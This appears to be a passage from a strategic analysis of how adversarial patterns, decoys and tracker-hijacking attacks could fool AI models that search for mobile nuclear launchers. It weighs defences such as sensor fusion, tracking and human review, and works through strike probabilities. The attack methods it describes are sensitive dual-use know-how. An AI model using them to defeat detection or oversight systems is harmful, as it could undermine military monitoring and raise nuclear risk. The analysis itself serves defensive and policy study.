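The searching side can keep spare models to use if it fears that an enemy has stolen its current one. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the searching side splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. Switching to a spare turns the thief's white-box attack back into a black-box attack.

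Splitting the training data among several models gives each one less to learn from. Under a black-box attack, three models that each trained on a third of the data classified only 10 to 12 percent of images correctly, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all of it. All of these scores are poor, since guessing gets 10 percent. Splitting would do particular harm with launchers, because 100 images divided among three models would leave each with about 33.

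The searching side could instead train every spare model on all the data, which would make the spares stronger but might leave them with shared weaknesses. Giving them different architectures may not prevent this, since the strongest of the newer attacks usually transferred from a convolutional network to a transformer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried shuffling the pixels of each image before passing it to the model. If attackers can't reproduce the shuffling, they design their pattern for the wrong arrangement of pixels, which makes the attack much weaker even if they know a lot about the model. But shuffling also destroys the edges and shapes that convolutional networks recognize from neighboring pixels, and the model's accuracy when there was no attack fell by 20 percent. With the same proportional loss, a search that used to find 95 of 100 launchers would find 76. A commander planning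 a disarming strike would have to accept missing 19 more launchers in exchange for protection against an attack that might not happen.

Running several models on the same scene at different magnifications would be less destructive. A pattern that fools one model may blur into gray at another scale, and an analyst can then check the scenes where the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach and think a patch is very unlikely to work at every scale. The approach should help most with sharp drone images. A launcher in a satellite image has so few pixels that shrinking the image soon removes the launcher as well as the pattern.

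Retraining works very well against a known attack, as the recovery from corner reflectors showed, but someone has to notice the attack first. Spot checks can help. Suppose a country has 100,000 ordinary trucks, and analysts recheck a random 1 percent of the vehicles that the model labeled harmless, or about 1,000 vehicles. If the model has mislabeled five launchers, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. With 40 mislabeled launchers, it is 33 percent. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to reveal a general failure of the model than the few missed launchers that would ruin a disarming strike.

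### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several kinds of sensor into one judgment. Its main attraction is that a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar or radio-signal collection. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the evidence.

Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss 10 percent of launchers and mistake 1 percent of ordinary trucks for launchers, and their errors are independent. The searching side can raise an alarm when any one, at least two, or all three of them report a launcher.

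| Sensors needed for an alarm | Launchers missed, no attack | Launchers missed when a pattern always fools the camera | False alarms from 100,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 2,970 |
| Any two | 2.8% | 19% | 30 |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 0.1 |

The rule that misses the fewest launchers also flags more trucks than analysts can review. Requiring two sensors to agree cuts the false alarms to a manageable number, but an attacker who fools only the camera can then raise the share of launchers missed from 2.8 to 19 percent.

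The crew can also stay off the radio, so that the receiver detects nothing and an alarm under the two-sensor rule needs both the camera and the radar. A pattern that fools the camera then prevents any alarm, even though the radar still detects the launcher nine times out of ten. A better system would treat radio silence as missing evidence instead of a vote against a launcher. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that simple majority voting is good enough, because conditions that cause errors in one sensor's model may cause errors in another's.

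Their example of a badly built system is a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later as an unknown object. The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and to "bicycle" again. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It treated her as stationary or as traveling along the next lane, and predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened.

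Zhang and colleagues infer from the timeline that the car wasn't fusing its data and relied on individual sensors as detections appeared. The NTSB says the car did fuse data from the three systems, but gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent observations. On either account, the car detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to make good use of the information. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the company's simulation of the crash, the updated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

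A launcher search could make the same mistake if its software labeled one vehicle a "crane truck" on a radar pass and a "launcher" in the next photograph, then treated it as two objects. Zhang and colleagues recommend matching every new detection to the objects already on record, whatever their labels. An attack that changes only the label would then not break the track.

Their claim that adversarial attacks are limited to one type of sensor is less convincing. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and lidar together, and a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. Fooling one sensor may also be enough to cause a failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that moderate distortion of the camera image alone caused severe failures in models that combine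 camera and radar data. These models merge the two streams during processing, so an error in one can spread to the final result.

This research concerns cars, which sense objects at short range. A launcher crew would probably find it much harder to build something that fooled both a satellite's camera and its radar from directions the crew couldn't predict, although the crew could still hide the launcher from both sensors in a tunnel.

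### Tracking over time

If an attack fails occasionally, the searching side can try to catch the failures by watching for longer. Zhang and colleagues assumed a patch that works in 99 percent of video frames, which gave them their figure of one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. In a minute, the model would detect the launcher in 18 of 1,800 frames on average. The chance of missing it in all 1,800 would be 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 70 million.

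Those odds hold only if the patch works or fails independently in each frame, which is unlikely when successive frames look so similar. The table shows what happens when it works or fails in groups of frames. In every row, the patch works in 99 percent of frames on average.

| Frames that succeed or fail together | Independent chances in a minute | Chance of at least one correct detection |
|---|---|---|
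| None | 1,800 | Almost 100% |
| All frames within each second | 60 | 45% |
| All frames within each 10 seconds | 6 | 6% |
| All frames within the minute | 1 | 1% |

The last row shows a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many detections fail together. More video from the same position doesn't help much, but a change of view might, so a drone would do better to circle the launcher than to hover.

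*AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on fixed cameras that detect pedestrians, found this difference in practice. A detector that combines information over time filtered out patterns whose effect varied from frame to frame, but a pattern that worked consistently across views kept the detector from registering the person at all.

Even 18 correct detections a minute might not give the searching side a track. Trackers often ignore isolated detections because so many are false alarms. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes a typical tracker for self-driving cars, which starts following an object only after it has been detected in six consecutive frames. If the model has an independent 1 percent chance of detecting the launcher in each frame, the chance that it detects the launcher in any given six consecutive frames is one in a trillion.

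Zhang and colleagues assume a more sophisticated algorithm that can connect the occasional detections. Such an algorithm is possible, but it would have trouble telling launchers from ordinary traffic. If the model mistook a timber truck for a launcher in 1 percent of frames, the truck would produce the same record as a launcher detected at that rate.

A tracker is harder to evade once it has started following a vehicle. The tracker that Jia, Lu and colleagues studied drops an object only after 60 frames without a detection, so they calculated that an attack that only hides the object would have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time. Their easier attack makes the detector report the object slightly to one side, so that the tracker infers a false direction of travel and loses the real object. Altering three consecutive frames of driving video in this way worked almost every time, while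 hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25 percent of the time.

Earlier attacks altered video files, but *PapMOT* (2025) used printed patches to disrupt how trackers link people's positions from frame to frame. On a busy road, a similar attack might make a tracker switch from a launcher to the truck beside it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) treats corrupting a track over time as a separate test from causing errors in individual frames.

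The 3.3-second figure also depends on continuous video. The SkySat satellites pass over a given place about six times a day. Even in clear weather, a model that missed the launcher 99 percent of the time would detect it about once every 17 days. With the 50 daily radar passes in Lieber and Press's scenario, it would detect the launcher about once every two days. Passes hours apart differ in light and viewing angle, so the model's errors are probably more independent between passes than between video frames. But a launcher can drive hundreds of kilometers in two days, so detections that far apart would not form a usable track.

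Repeated passes are much more useful against weak attacks, and most physical attacks so far have been weak. A pattern that fools the model half the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of fooling it on every one of ten independent passes. But the searching side would need to know that the passes were independent, and it can't test that on a pattern it hasn't discovered.

### Human review

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people check the AI's positive detections before anyone acts on them. This is a good way to reject trucks and poor decoys, but an analyst will see a launcher that the model missed only if another sensor detects it or a spot check happens to include it.

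The hiding side can exploit the time review takes. In the earlier example of a country with 200 launchers and 100,000 trucks, one pass produced 1,190 alarms, of which 190 were real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 50 analysts need about two hours. If the hiding side then puts out 2,000 decoys that each trigger an alarm, the same analysts need more than five hours, and a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 200 kilometers away by the time they finish.

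The searching side could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more real launchers. It could also hire more analysts, though reading radar images takes special training. Zhang and colleagues note that if neither is enough, the searching side may have to ignore the AI.

The Uber crash shows the limits of human review as well as of sensor fusion. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the driver took over. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone. According to the NTSB, she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

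Intelligence analysts have a different job, but they may also stop looking closely after confirming hundreds of correct detections. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and added a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. A military could likewise have two analysts check each detection, but this would double the work while decoys were also adding to it.

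### The time available for a correction

Hardening, sensor fusion and tracking can work even if the searching side never notices the attack, but retraining can work only if it does. Developing a software fix takes days or weeks, and Zhang and colleagues allow additional weeks to train personnel in any new procedures.

In a conventional war, a launcher that the model missed may expose its disguise by firing. Satellites detect the launch, and analysts can find the vehicle in earlier images of the site and use those images to retrain the model.

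Before a first strike, the searching side would have to find the weaknesses in its model. If it learns that it missed a launcher only when the launcher fires, even an update installed within hours comes too late to prevent that retaliation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks in simulations or physical tests, which should expose some weaknesses. But the searching side would be testing its model against guesses about what the hiding side has in storage.

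## How detection errors change the odds of a disarming strike

If a search misses one launcher in a hundred and the enemy has a hundred launchers, at least one nuclear missile will probably survive. A simple model shows how quickly such misses add up, using illustrative figures because the real ones are secret or unknown.

Suppose the searching side has the same chance, p, of finding and destroying each launcher, and that the outcomes are independent. With 100 launchers, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰, and the average number of survivors is 100 × (1 − p). The table gives the chance that none survives for forces of three sizes.

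| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers | 100 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

Raising p to 99.9 percent is very hard because p covers every step from the first radar pass to the explosion. If the attacker has to detect, recognize, track and hit each launcher, and each step works 99 percent of the time, p is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers is then less than 2 percent. Even an attacker that knows exactly where every launcher is needs three warheads per launcher to reach 99.9 percent if one warhead in ten fails.

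### When one disguise works on many launchers

The calculations so far assume that missing one launcher doesn't make the searching side more likely to miss the next. But if every launcher carries the same pattern, a single flaw in the model could make it miss many of them at once.

Suppose p is normally 0.999, but there is a 10 percent chance that the hiding side's attack works and p falls to 0.5. The average number of survivors rises from 0.1 to about 5 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50), but the chance that none survives is still about 81 percent (0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰⁰). Averaged over both cases, p is about 0.949. If p were always 0.949 and the misses were independent, the chance that none survives would be only about 0.5 percent.

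The average number of surviving launchers is therefore misleading. If misses are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that between one and ten launchers survive. With the common-mode failure, the attacker usually destroys every launcher, but one time in ten about 50 survive.

Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, made the same distinction for attacks on missile silos. If an error varies randomly from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 independent trials, and the result will be close to the average. But some errors, such as those caused by wind over the target, push many warheads off course in the same direction, so those warheads amount to a single trial, which can easily go badly.

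Recognition software can fail this way even when nobody is attacking it. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only 25 percent of the time, although it estimated its success rate at 90 percent.

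The hiding side can reduce its chance of complete defeat by using several patterns. In the next table, each pattern has an independent 10 percent chance of working, and about five launchers survive on average in every row.

| Patterns used on 100 launchers | Chance that none survives | Chance that more than 30 survive |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern on all of them | 81% | 10% |
| Ten patterns, each on ten launchers | 32% | Less than 0.1% |
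| A different pattern on each launcher | 0.5% | Practically zero |

Going from one pattern to ten cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 81 to 32 percent, even though each pattern is no more effective. In practice, ten patterns designed on the same surrogate models would tend to work or fail together, so the true figure would probably be between 32 and 81 percent.

### What a cautious or a reckless leader would decide

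When the hiding side uses one pattern, the chance of complete success is roughly (1 − q) × p¹⁰⁰, where q is the chance that the pattern works. If q is 10 percent, better sensors and weapons can't raise the striking side's odds much above 90 percent unless they also defeat the pattern. The chance of complete success depends little on how much a working pattern degrades the search. If p fell only to 0.95 instead of 0.5, that chance would still be about 81 percent, although the average number of survivors would be about 0.6 instead of 5.

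In this example, the hiding side's attack lowers the chance of complete success from 90 percent to 81 percent. If leaders looked only at that chance, the attack would deter only those who would accept 90 percent but not 81. A cautious leader who insists on 99 percent wouldn't strike even without the attack, and a reckless one who would accept 75 percent would strike in either case. To bring the chance of complete success below 50 percent, the hiding side would need an attack with at least a 45 percent chance of working.

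Leaders may also consider how bad a failure would be. Bunn and Tsipis expect anyone planning a nuclear first strike to ask, "What is the worst plausible outcome?" The hiding side's adversarial attack worsens that outcome from one or two surviving launchers to about 50. This could deter a leader who would risk losing one city but not dozens, even though the chance of complete success falls by only nine percentage points.

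Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent relies on this kind of doubt, which he calls "first strike uncertainty", to keep an opponent from being confident of a completely successful disarming strike. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and how high that is depends on the leader. The leader's estimate of q also matters, since nobody can measure q in peacetime. A cautious leader might assume q is 30 percent, which would put the chance of success at 63 percent, while a reckless one might assume it is zero.

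### What false alarms cost

The attacker must also check vehicles that the model mistakes for launchers. Suppose there are 100 launchers and 100,000 similar vehicles, and the model detects every launcher. As in the earlier examples, 50 analysts spend five minutes on each alarm.

| | 0.1% of other vehicles trigger an alarm | 1% trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 9% |
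| Time to review every alarm | 20 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Warheads needed to attack every alarm without review | 400–3,200 | 2,200–17,600 |

The warhead figures assume 2 to 16 warheads per vehicle, a range taken from *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007). Li considered an American submarine-launched missile that takes 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 20 kilometers an hour could reach any road within about 4.6 kilometers. At China's average road density, that area contains about 11 kilometers of road. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within about 2.9 kilometers, so two warheads would cover the roads. At 40 kilometers an hour, the launcher could go twice as far, and the attacker would need eight warheads to cover four times as much road. If the roads were so dense that the attacker had to cover the whole area, it would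 need 4 warheads at the lower speed and 16 at the higher one.

Li counted about 3,100 U.S. warheads deployed on long-range missiles. At the lower false-alarm rate, the United States could spare enough warheads to attack every alarm if the vehicles moved slowly. At the higher rate, attacking every alarm would take more than two-thirds of those warheads even in the best case, and about 90 percent of the targets would be ordinary trucks with people in and around them. The United States would also want to keep many warheads in reserve to deter Russia.

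Having analysts review detections reduces the number of warheads needed, but if the tracker loses a launcher during the review, the area to attack grows with the square of the time between that loss and the warheads' arrival. In Li's model, adding 20 minutes of review to the 14-minute flight would raise the number of warheads needed for a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour from 8 to more than 45.

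Reviewers can also mistake real launchers for trucks. If they do this with 1 percent of launchers, p falls from 0.999 to about 0.989, and the chance of destroying all 100 falls from 90 to 33 percent. In this example, the reviewers' small error rate reduces the chance of complete success more than the hiding side's attack on the model does.

The hiding side could also make its launchers look like ordinary trucks. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet program of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked identical to a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They conclude that no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. A model working only from such images would have to flag every semi-truck to catch every launcher.

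### What published models assume about recognition

Published estimates of launcher survival depend heavily on assumptions about finding and recognizing the launchers. Li's paper shows this by considering the DF-31, a Chinese missile, both with and without knowledge of its location.

Li first assumes that the United States knows the location of each of about 20 Chinese launchers when it attacks. In that case, China can't count on any of them surviving. Even if the launchers drove at 90 kilometers an hour on a very dense road network, destroying them would take 1,600 warheads, or 80 per launcher, and American submarines carried 1,632 of the 100-kiloton type alone.

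Li then concludes that a planned American system of 21 radar satellites couldn't follow the launchers continuously if China took simple countermeasures. The radar would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing a launcher on a road beside three-story buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. A flat-sided metal cover could greatly weaken a launcher's radar echo, and cutting the echo to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

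In this scenario, the radar follows a moving launcher that it or another sensor has already identified. When the launcher turns, it briefly moves neither toward nor away from the satellite, so moving-target radar loses it. If this happens at a busy intersection, the radar can't distinguish the launcher from the other vehicles that reappear. A recognition model could pick out the launcher again in a SAR image. An adversarial attack that fooled the model would restore the protection that Li expected from the intersection.

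*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulates how well different groups of radar satellites would detect mobile launchers and combines the results with a model of the attack. Tracking would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald concludes that such systems are unlikely to undermine mobile missiles, because the countermeasures are cheap or already available. The number of satellites mainly reflects the cost of observing the launchers, so an AI model that confused launchers with trucks would be a further obstacle.

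The best-known calculations for China's whole arsenal are in Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). Wu modeled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Because China still appears to have considered its deterrent adequate, Wu infers that it sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

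CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force in 2035. In the model, China moves its mobile launchers to underground sites in a crisis, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them. Very few launchers survive an attack in peacetime. If China's forces are on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

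These calculations use a chance of detecting a launcher that CSIS derives from Wu's study, so they can't establish whether a recognition model would do as well against a new disguise. If the 22 survivors are an average, the same figure could result from U.S. strikes that almost always leave about 22 launchers, or from strikes that usually leave very few but occasionally leave most of the force. A common-mode failure, in which one flaw causes the model to miss many launchers at once, could produce the second pattern.

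### When the aim is to limit damage

An attacker that wants to limit damage can accept some survivors. According to War on the Rocks, a standard condition for first-strike stability is that each side must have enough warheads left after an exchange of counterforce attacks to cause "unacceptable damage". The attacker therefore needs to estimate how likely it is to keep the number of survivors below that level. The table compares independent misses with the common-mode failure from the earlier example. About five of the 100 launchers survive on average in both cases.

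| Most surviving launchers the attacker will accept | Chance of staying within the limit, independent misses | Chance of staying within the limit, common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 81% |
| 2 | 11% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |

An attacker that can't accept any surviving launchers is much better off with a common-mode failure, because most of the time the failure doesn't happen. An attacker that can accept ten survivors is better off with independent misses, which almost never leave more than ten. Putting the same pattern on every launcher could therefore be a poor defense against a disarming strike but work better against an attacker that only wants to limit damage.

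Even if the hiding side fools the AI, the strike in this example still destroys about 50 launchers, so the deception may not deter a leader who expects all 100 missiles to be launched anyway.

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 shows how useful a very incomplete search can be. According to CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's prewar force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next waves. If the claim is accurate, the campaign considerably reduced the damage to Israel, even though about 240 launchers remained.

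Analysts disagree about whether the United States should keep a damage-limiting capability against China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) treat the choice as central to American nuclear strategy and say it has received little public attention. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, calculated the results of a nuclear exchange and found that each country was vulnerable to the other, but the much larger American arsenal might still have allowed the United States to reduce its own risk under some conditions.

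Missile defense could stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers, and pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers it essential to a successful first strike. According to the essay, the United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If five launchers survived and each fired one missile with a single warhead and no decoys, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each missile and would have about a 99 percent chance of stopping all five. If 50 launchers survived, the interceptors would stop about 24 missiles and 26 would get through. Missile defense would therefore help much more when a few launchers are missed independently than when a common-mode failure causes many to be missed at once.

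Interceptors can have common-mode failures too. According to Fetter and Sankaran, incoming missiles in the 1991 Gulf War broke up as they reentered the atmosphere, and the unexpected debris interfered with the Patriot defense system. Engineers had to make 11 software changes before the system worked against those missiles. If decoys caused a similar problem, firing eight interceptors at each missile would help much less than calculated.

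### Submarines and silos

Many nuclear-armed states don't rely on mobile launchers alone. An attacker's chance of completely disarming such a state is its chance of destroying all the mobile launchers multiplied by its chances of destroying the submarines and silos, if the outcomes are independent.

Suppose the hiding side also has one missile submarine at sea, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of sinking it before it fires. The chance that the disarming strike succeeds completely is then about 9 percent without an attack on the launcher-tracking AI and 8 percent with one. Fooling the AI hardly changes the odds because the submarine already makes the strike very unlikely to succeed. It matters most for a state that depends almost entirely on mobile launchers.

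CSIS argues that China is closer to that position than its growing arsenal suggests. China always has one of its six missile submarines on patrol, but these submarines are noisy. In a crisis, American and allied forces could probably confine them to waters from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States.

Silos don't depend on disguise, because satellites can find them during construction. CSIS expects none of China's current silos to survive an accurate American attack. By 2035, even if China loaded all its new silos with armed missiles, it could expect no more than two or three to survive. Even that few would be a serious problem for a disarming strike. If an average of 2.5 missiles survived and the misses were independent, the chance that none survived would be about 8 percent. By this measure, fully loaded silos would protect China better than an attack on the AI that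 had a 10 percent chance of working.

Estimates of how many silos a strike would destroy are also uncertain. Bunn and Tsipis considered a Soviet attack that used two warheads against each American silo and was expected to destroy 72 percent of the silos. The share fell to 45 percent when they assumed that the warheads were somewhat less accurate, reliable and powerful than expected, that the silos were stronger, and that the first explosions interfered with later warheads. The state under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, although CSIS notes that China has only three early-warning satellites.

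A surprise attack in peacetime could avoid most of the search for mobile launchers. Pimpale points out that Russia and China usually keep these vehicles in garrisons, where they are fixed targets, and therefore considers a surprise attack the most feasible kind. If an attacker already knows which garrison a launcher is in and destroys the whole site, a pattern that fools the recognition model would not protect the launcher.

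## What each side can know about whether an attack works

An attack on the searching side's AI can save launchers even if nobody knew about it beforehand, but it can deter a strike only if the leader considering the strike believes the attack might work. Drawing on three workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Geist and Lohn concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals think it can do as on what it can actually do. Both sides have to form these beliefs in peacetime, from weak evidence.

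### What the searching side can test

The searching side can test its model on stored images and on its own trucks during exercises. It can sometimes also test the model on the rival's real launchers. If a launcher leaves its garrison on Tuesday and returns on Friday, analysts can check how often the model detected it in images from the days between.

The searching side would need a great many of these tests to show that the model is accurate enough for a disarming strike. To be 95 percent confident that the model misses no more than one launcher in 1,000, that side would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent), and few countries have even 300 launchers to practice on.

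Resistance to deception is harder to establish, because 3,000 pictures of one disguise test the model against only that disguise. Suppose testers invent 20 different disguises and none of them works. Even if the rival's disguise were drawn at random from the same pool, its chance of working could still be as high as 14 percent, since at that rate all 20 test disguises would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the rival would pick a disguise it thought the testers had missed.

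Geist and Lohn write that testing against simulated adversaries is fully effective only if the tester can imagine every attack, an "impossibly tall order" that all military systems face. Users may also become overconfident in the model because it keeps finding undisguised launchers while the hiding side saves its best disguise for a crisis.

### What the hiding side can observe

The hiding side can test its disguise on surrogate models, but it gets only indirect signs of what the real model detected. If a drone turns toward a disguised launcher, or a satellite takes extra pictures of a supposedly empty valley, the disguise may have failed, or a radio intercept may have given the launcher away. If nothing happens, the disguise may have worked, or analysts may have found the launcher and taken care not to react. A spy inside the program would be far more useful than any of these signs.

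The Soviet Union had this problem with its missile submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts that in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking them and kept this secret. American leaders feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter if they found out. Until the Soviets did find out, from a spy ring in the US Navy, they were sending part of their deterrent toward the American coast without knowing how well the United States could follow it. Long says in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that they then built missiles with much longer range and kept the submarines close to home, where they could protect them.

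Secrecy also makes it hard to practice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly or not at all because its users have never tried it in realistic conditions. A launcher crew that has only fitted its reflectors inside a shed doesn't know whether they will stay in place on a rough road at night. But if the crew practices outdoors, satellites may record how the reflectors are arranged.

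### Whether to reveal a countermeasure

Green and Long write about what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the opponent learns about them. For example, a cyberattack that disables missiles through a software flaw may fail if the enemy learns of the flaw and fixes it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

Green and Long compare a secret capability of this kind to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which automatically retaliates for a nuclear attack but deters nobody because the Soviet Union hasn't announced it. A state could announce the capability without showing how it works, but Green and Long expect the opponent not to believe it. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may help the opponent develop a countermeasure.

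One suggestion is that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret military capability should consider how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the opponent could counter it. CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, was hard to replace and easy to counter, so the United States kept it secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their radio traffic. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

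The right choice can change over time. By the 1980s, American admirals were discussing submarine tracking fairly openly, including before Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

A pattern that fools a launcher-recognition model resembles CANOPY WING, because the searching side could photograph it and retrain the model within days or weeks. The general weakness of these models to such patterns is more like the noisy submarines, because researchers have known about it for more than a decade and still have no complete fix. The hiding side can therefore advertise the weakness without exposing its own pattern. The searching side's own scientists will confirm that the weakness is real, which partly solves the problem of disbelief.

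Any state could claim to have a pattern that defeats American AI, whether or not it had one, so such an announcement from North Korea would tell American leaders very little. A state hiding its missiles would also be announcing something that might not work, because it has never seen its pattern fool the real model. The United States, by contrast, knew that it could track submarines because it had done so.

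Green and Long write that one way to convince a rival that a capability works is to reveal what it does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Green and Long say only that the disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

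This would be harder with a disguised launcher. To prove that the disguise worked, the hiding side would have to say where the launcher had been while satellites were overhead. The searching side could then find the launcher in its stored images and use them to train its model to recognize the disguise. The exception is a disguise that leaves nothing for the model to learn. The Soviet Union, for example, planned to put a missile in a vehicle identical to an ordinary semi-truck. The hiding side could reveal that kind of disguise with much less risk.

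A state with ten patterns could demonstrate one on commercial models and keep the other nine secret. This would prove that it can design such patterns, though not that they fool the military model, and it would give the searching side an example to study. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that revealing a little may also lead rivals to spend money defending against something they only partly understand. If the searching side hardened its model in response, the model might get worse at finding undisguised launchers. That would help the hiding side even if its pattern had never worked against the military model.

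On International Security's podcast, Long doubts that revealing a capability in a crisis is usually worthwhile, because the opponent can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. This matters less to a state that fears a disarming strike within days, since it mainly needs to survive the immediate crisis. But that is also when its announcement would look most like a bluff.

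### When trust and performance don't match

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods", when people trust a technology more than its performance justifies, and "trust gaps", when they trust it less than its performance justifies. The aim is calibration, where trust matches performance. The table applies this idea to a search for missile launchers. The AI "works" if it finds launchers well enough for a disarming strike, despite any attempt by the hiding side to fool it.

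| | The AI works | The AI doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **The searching side trusts it** | Justified confidence: a strike is tempting and would probably succeed | Misplaced confidence: a strike is tempting and would fail |
| **The searching side doesn't trust it** | Needless doubt: a strike is unlikely, though it would probably succeed | Justified doubt: a strike is unlikely and would fail |

If the searching side is rightly confident that its AI can find the launchers, the hiding side could lose its whole deterrent, and only its rival's restraint protects it. If the searching side doubts an AI that does work, the hiding side is just as exposed but safer for now. That safety could disappear after one impressive exercise or a change of leader, even if the AI stays the same. The best case is that the searching side's doubt is justified, because the launchers would survive a strike and the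 searching side knows it.

The worst case is that the searching side starts a nuclear war because it is wrongly confident that it will face no retaliation, and surviving launchers then fire at its cities. The hiding side might fare about as badly if the disarming strike succeeded, but a failed strike devastates both countries.

With other military systems, people have both trusted automation when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also blames an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat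 system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

The table also shows the danger of keeping a countermeasure secret. If the searching side trusts an AI that works, a secret countermeasure makes its justified confidence misplaced, so a strike is no less likely but would fail. If the hiding side reveals the countermeasure and the searching side believes it, that misplaced confidence becomes justified doubt. If the hiding side reveals so much that the searching side patches the model, the searching side's confidence is justified again.

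The hiding side can also be wrong about its own countermeasure. If it trusts a pattern that doesn't work, it may leave launchers on the road that it would otherwise have put in tunnels, or take a harder line in a crisis than is safe. The danger is greatest when both sides are confident, because at least one of them must be wrong. Long explains in the podcast that secrecy makes this more likely because neither side can tell the other what it can really do, so both may be too optimistic about a war.

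The hiding side's false confidence could also be calming. Geist and Lohn describe a group of experts they call "Subversionists", who focus on how an adversary might trick an AI. In their view, a state that trusts its ability to avoid detection may trust its second-strike capability again, which restores stability. This could happen even if the trust were misplaced, as long as nobody tested it.

### How people respond to AI advice in experiments

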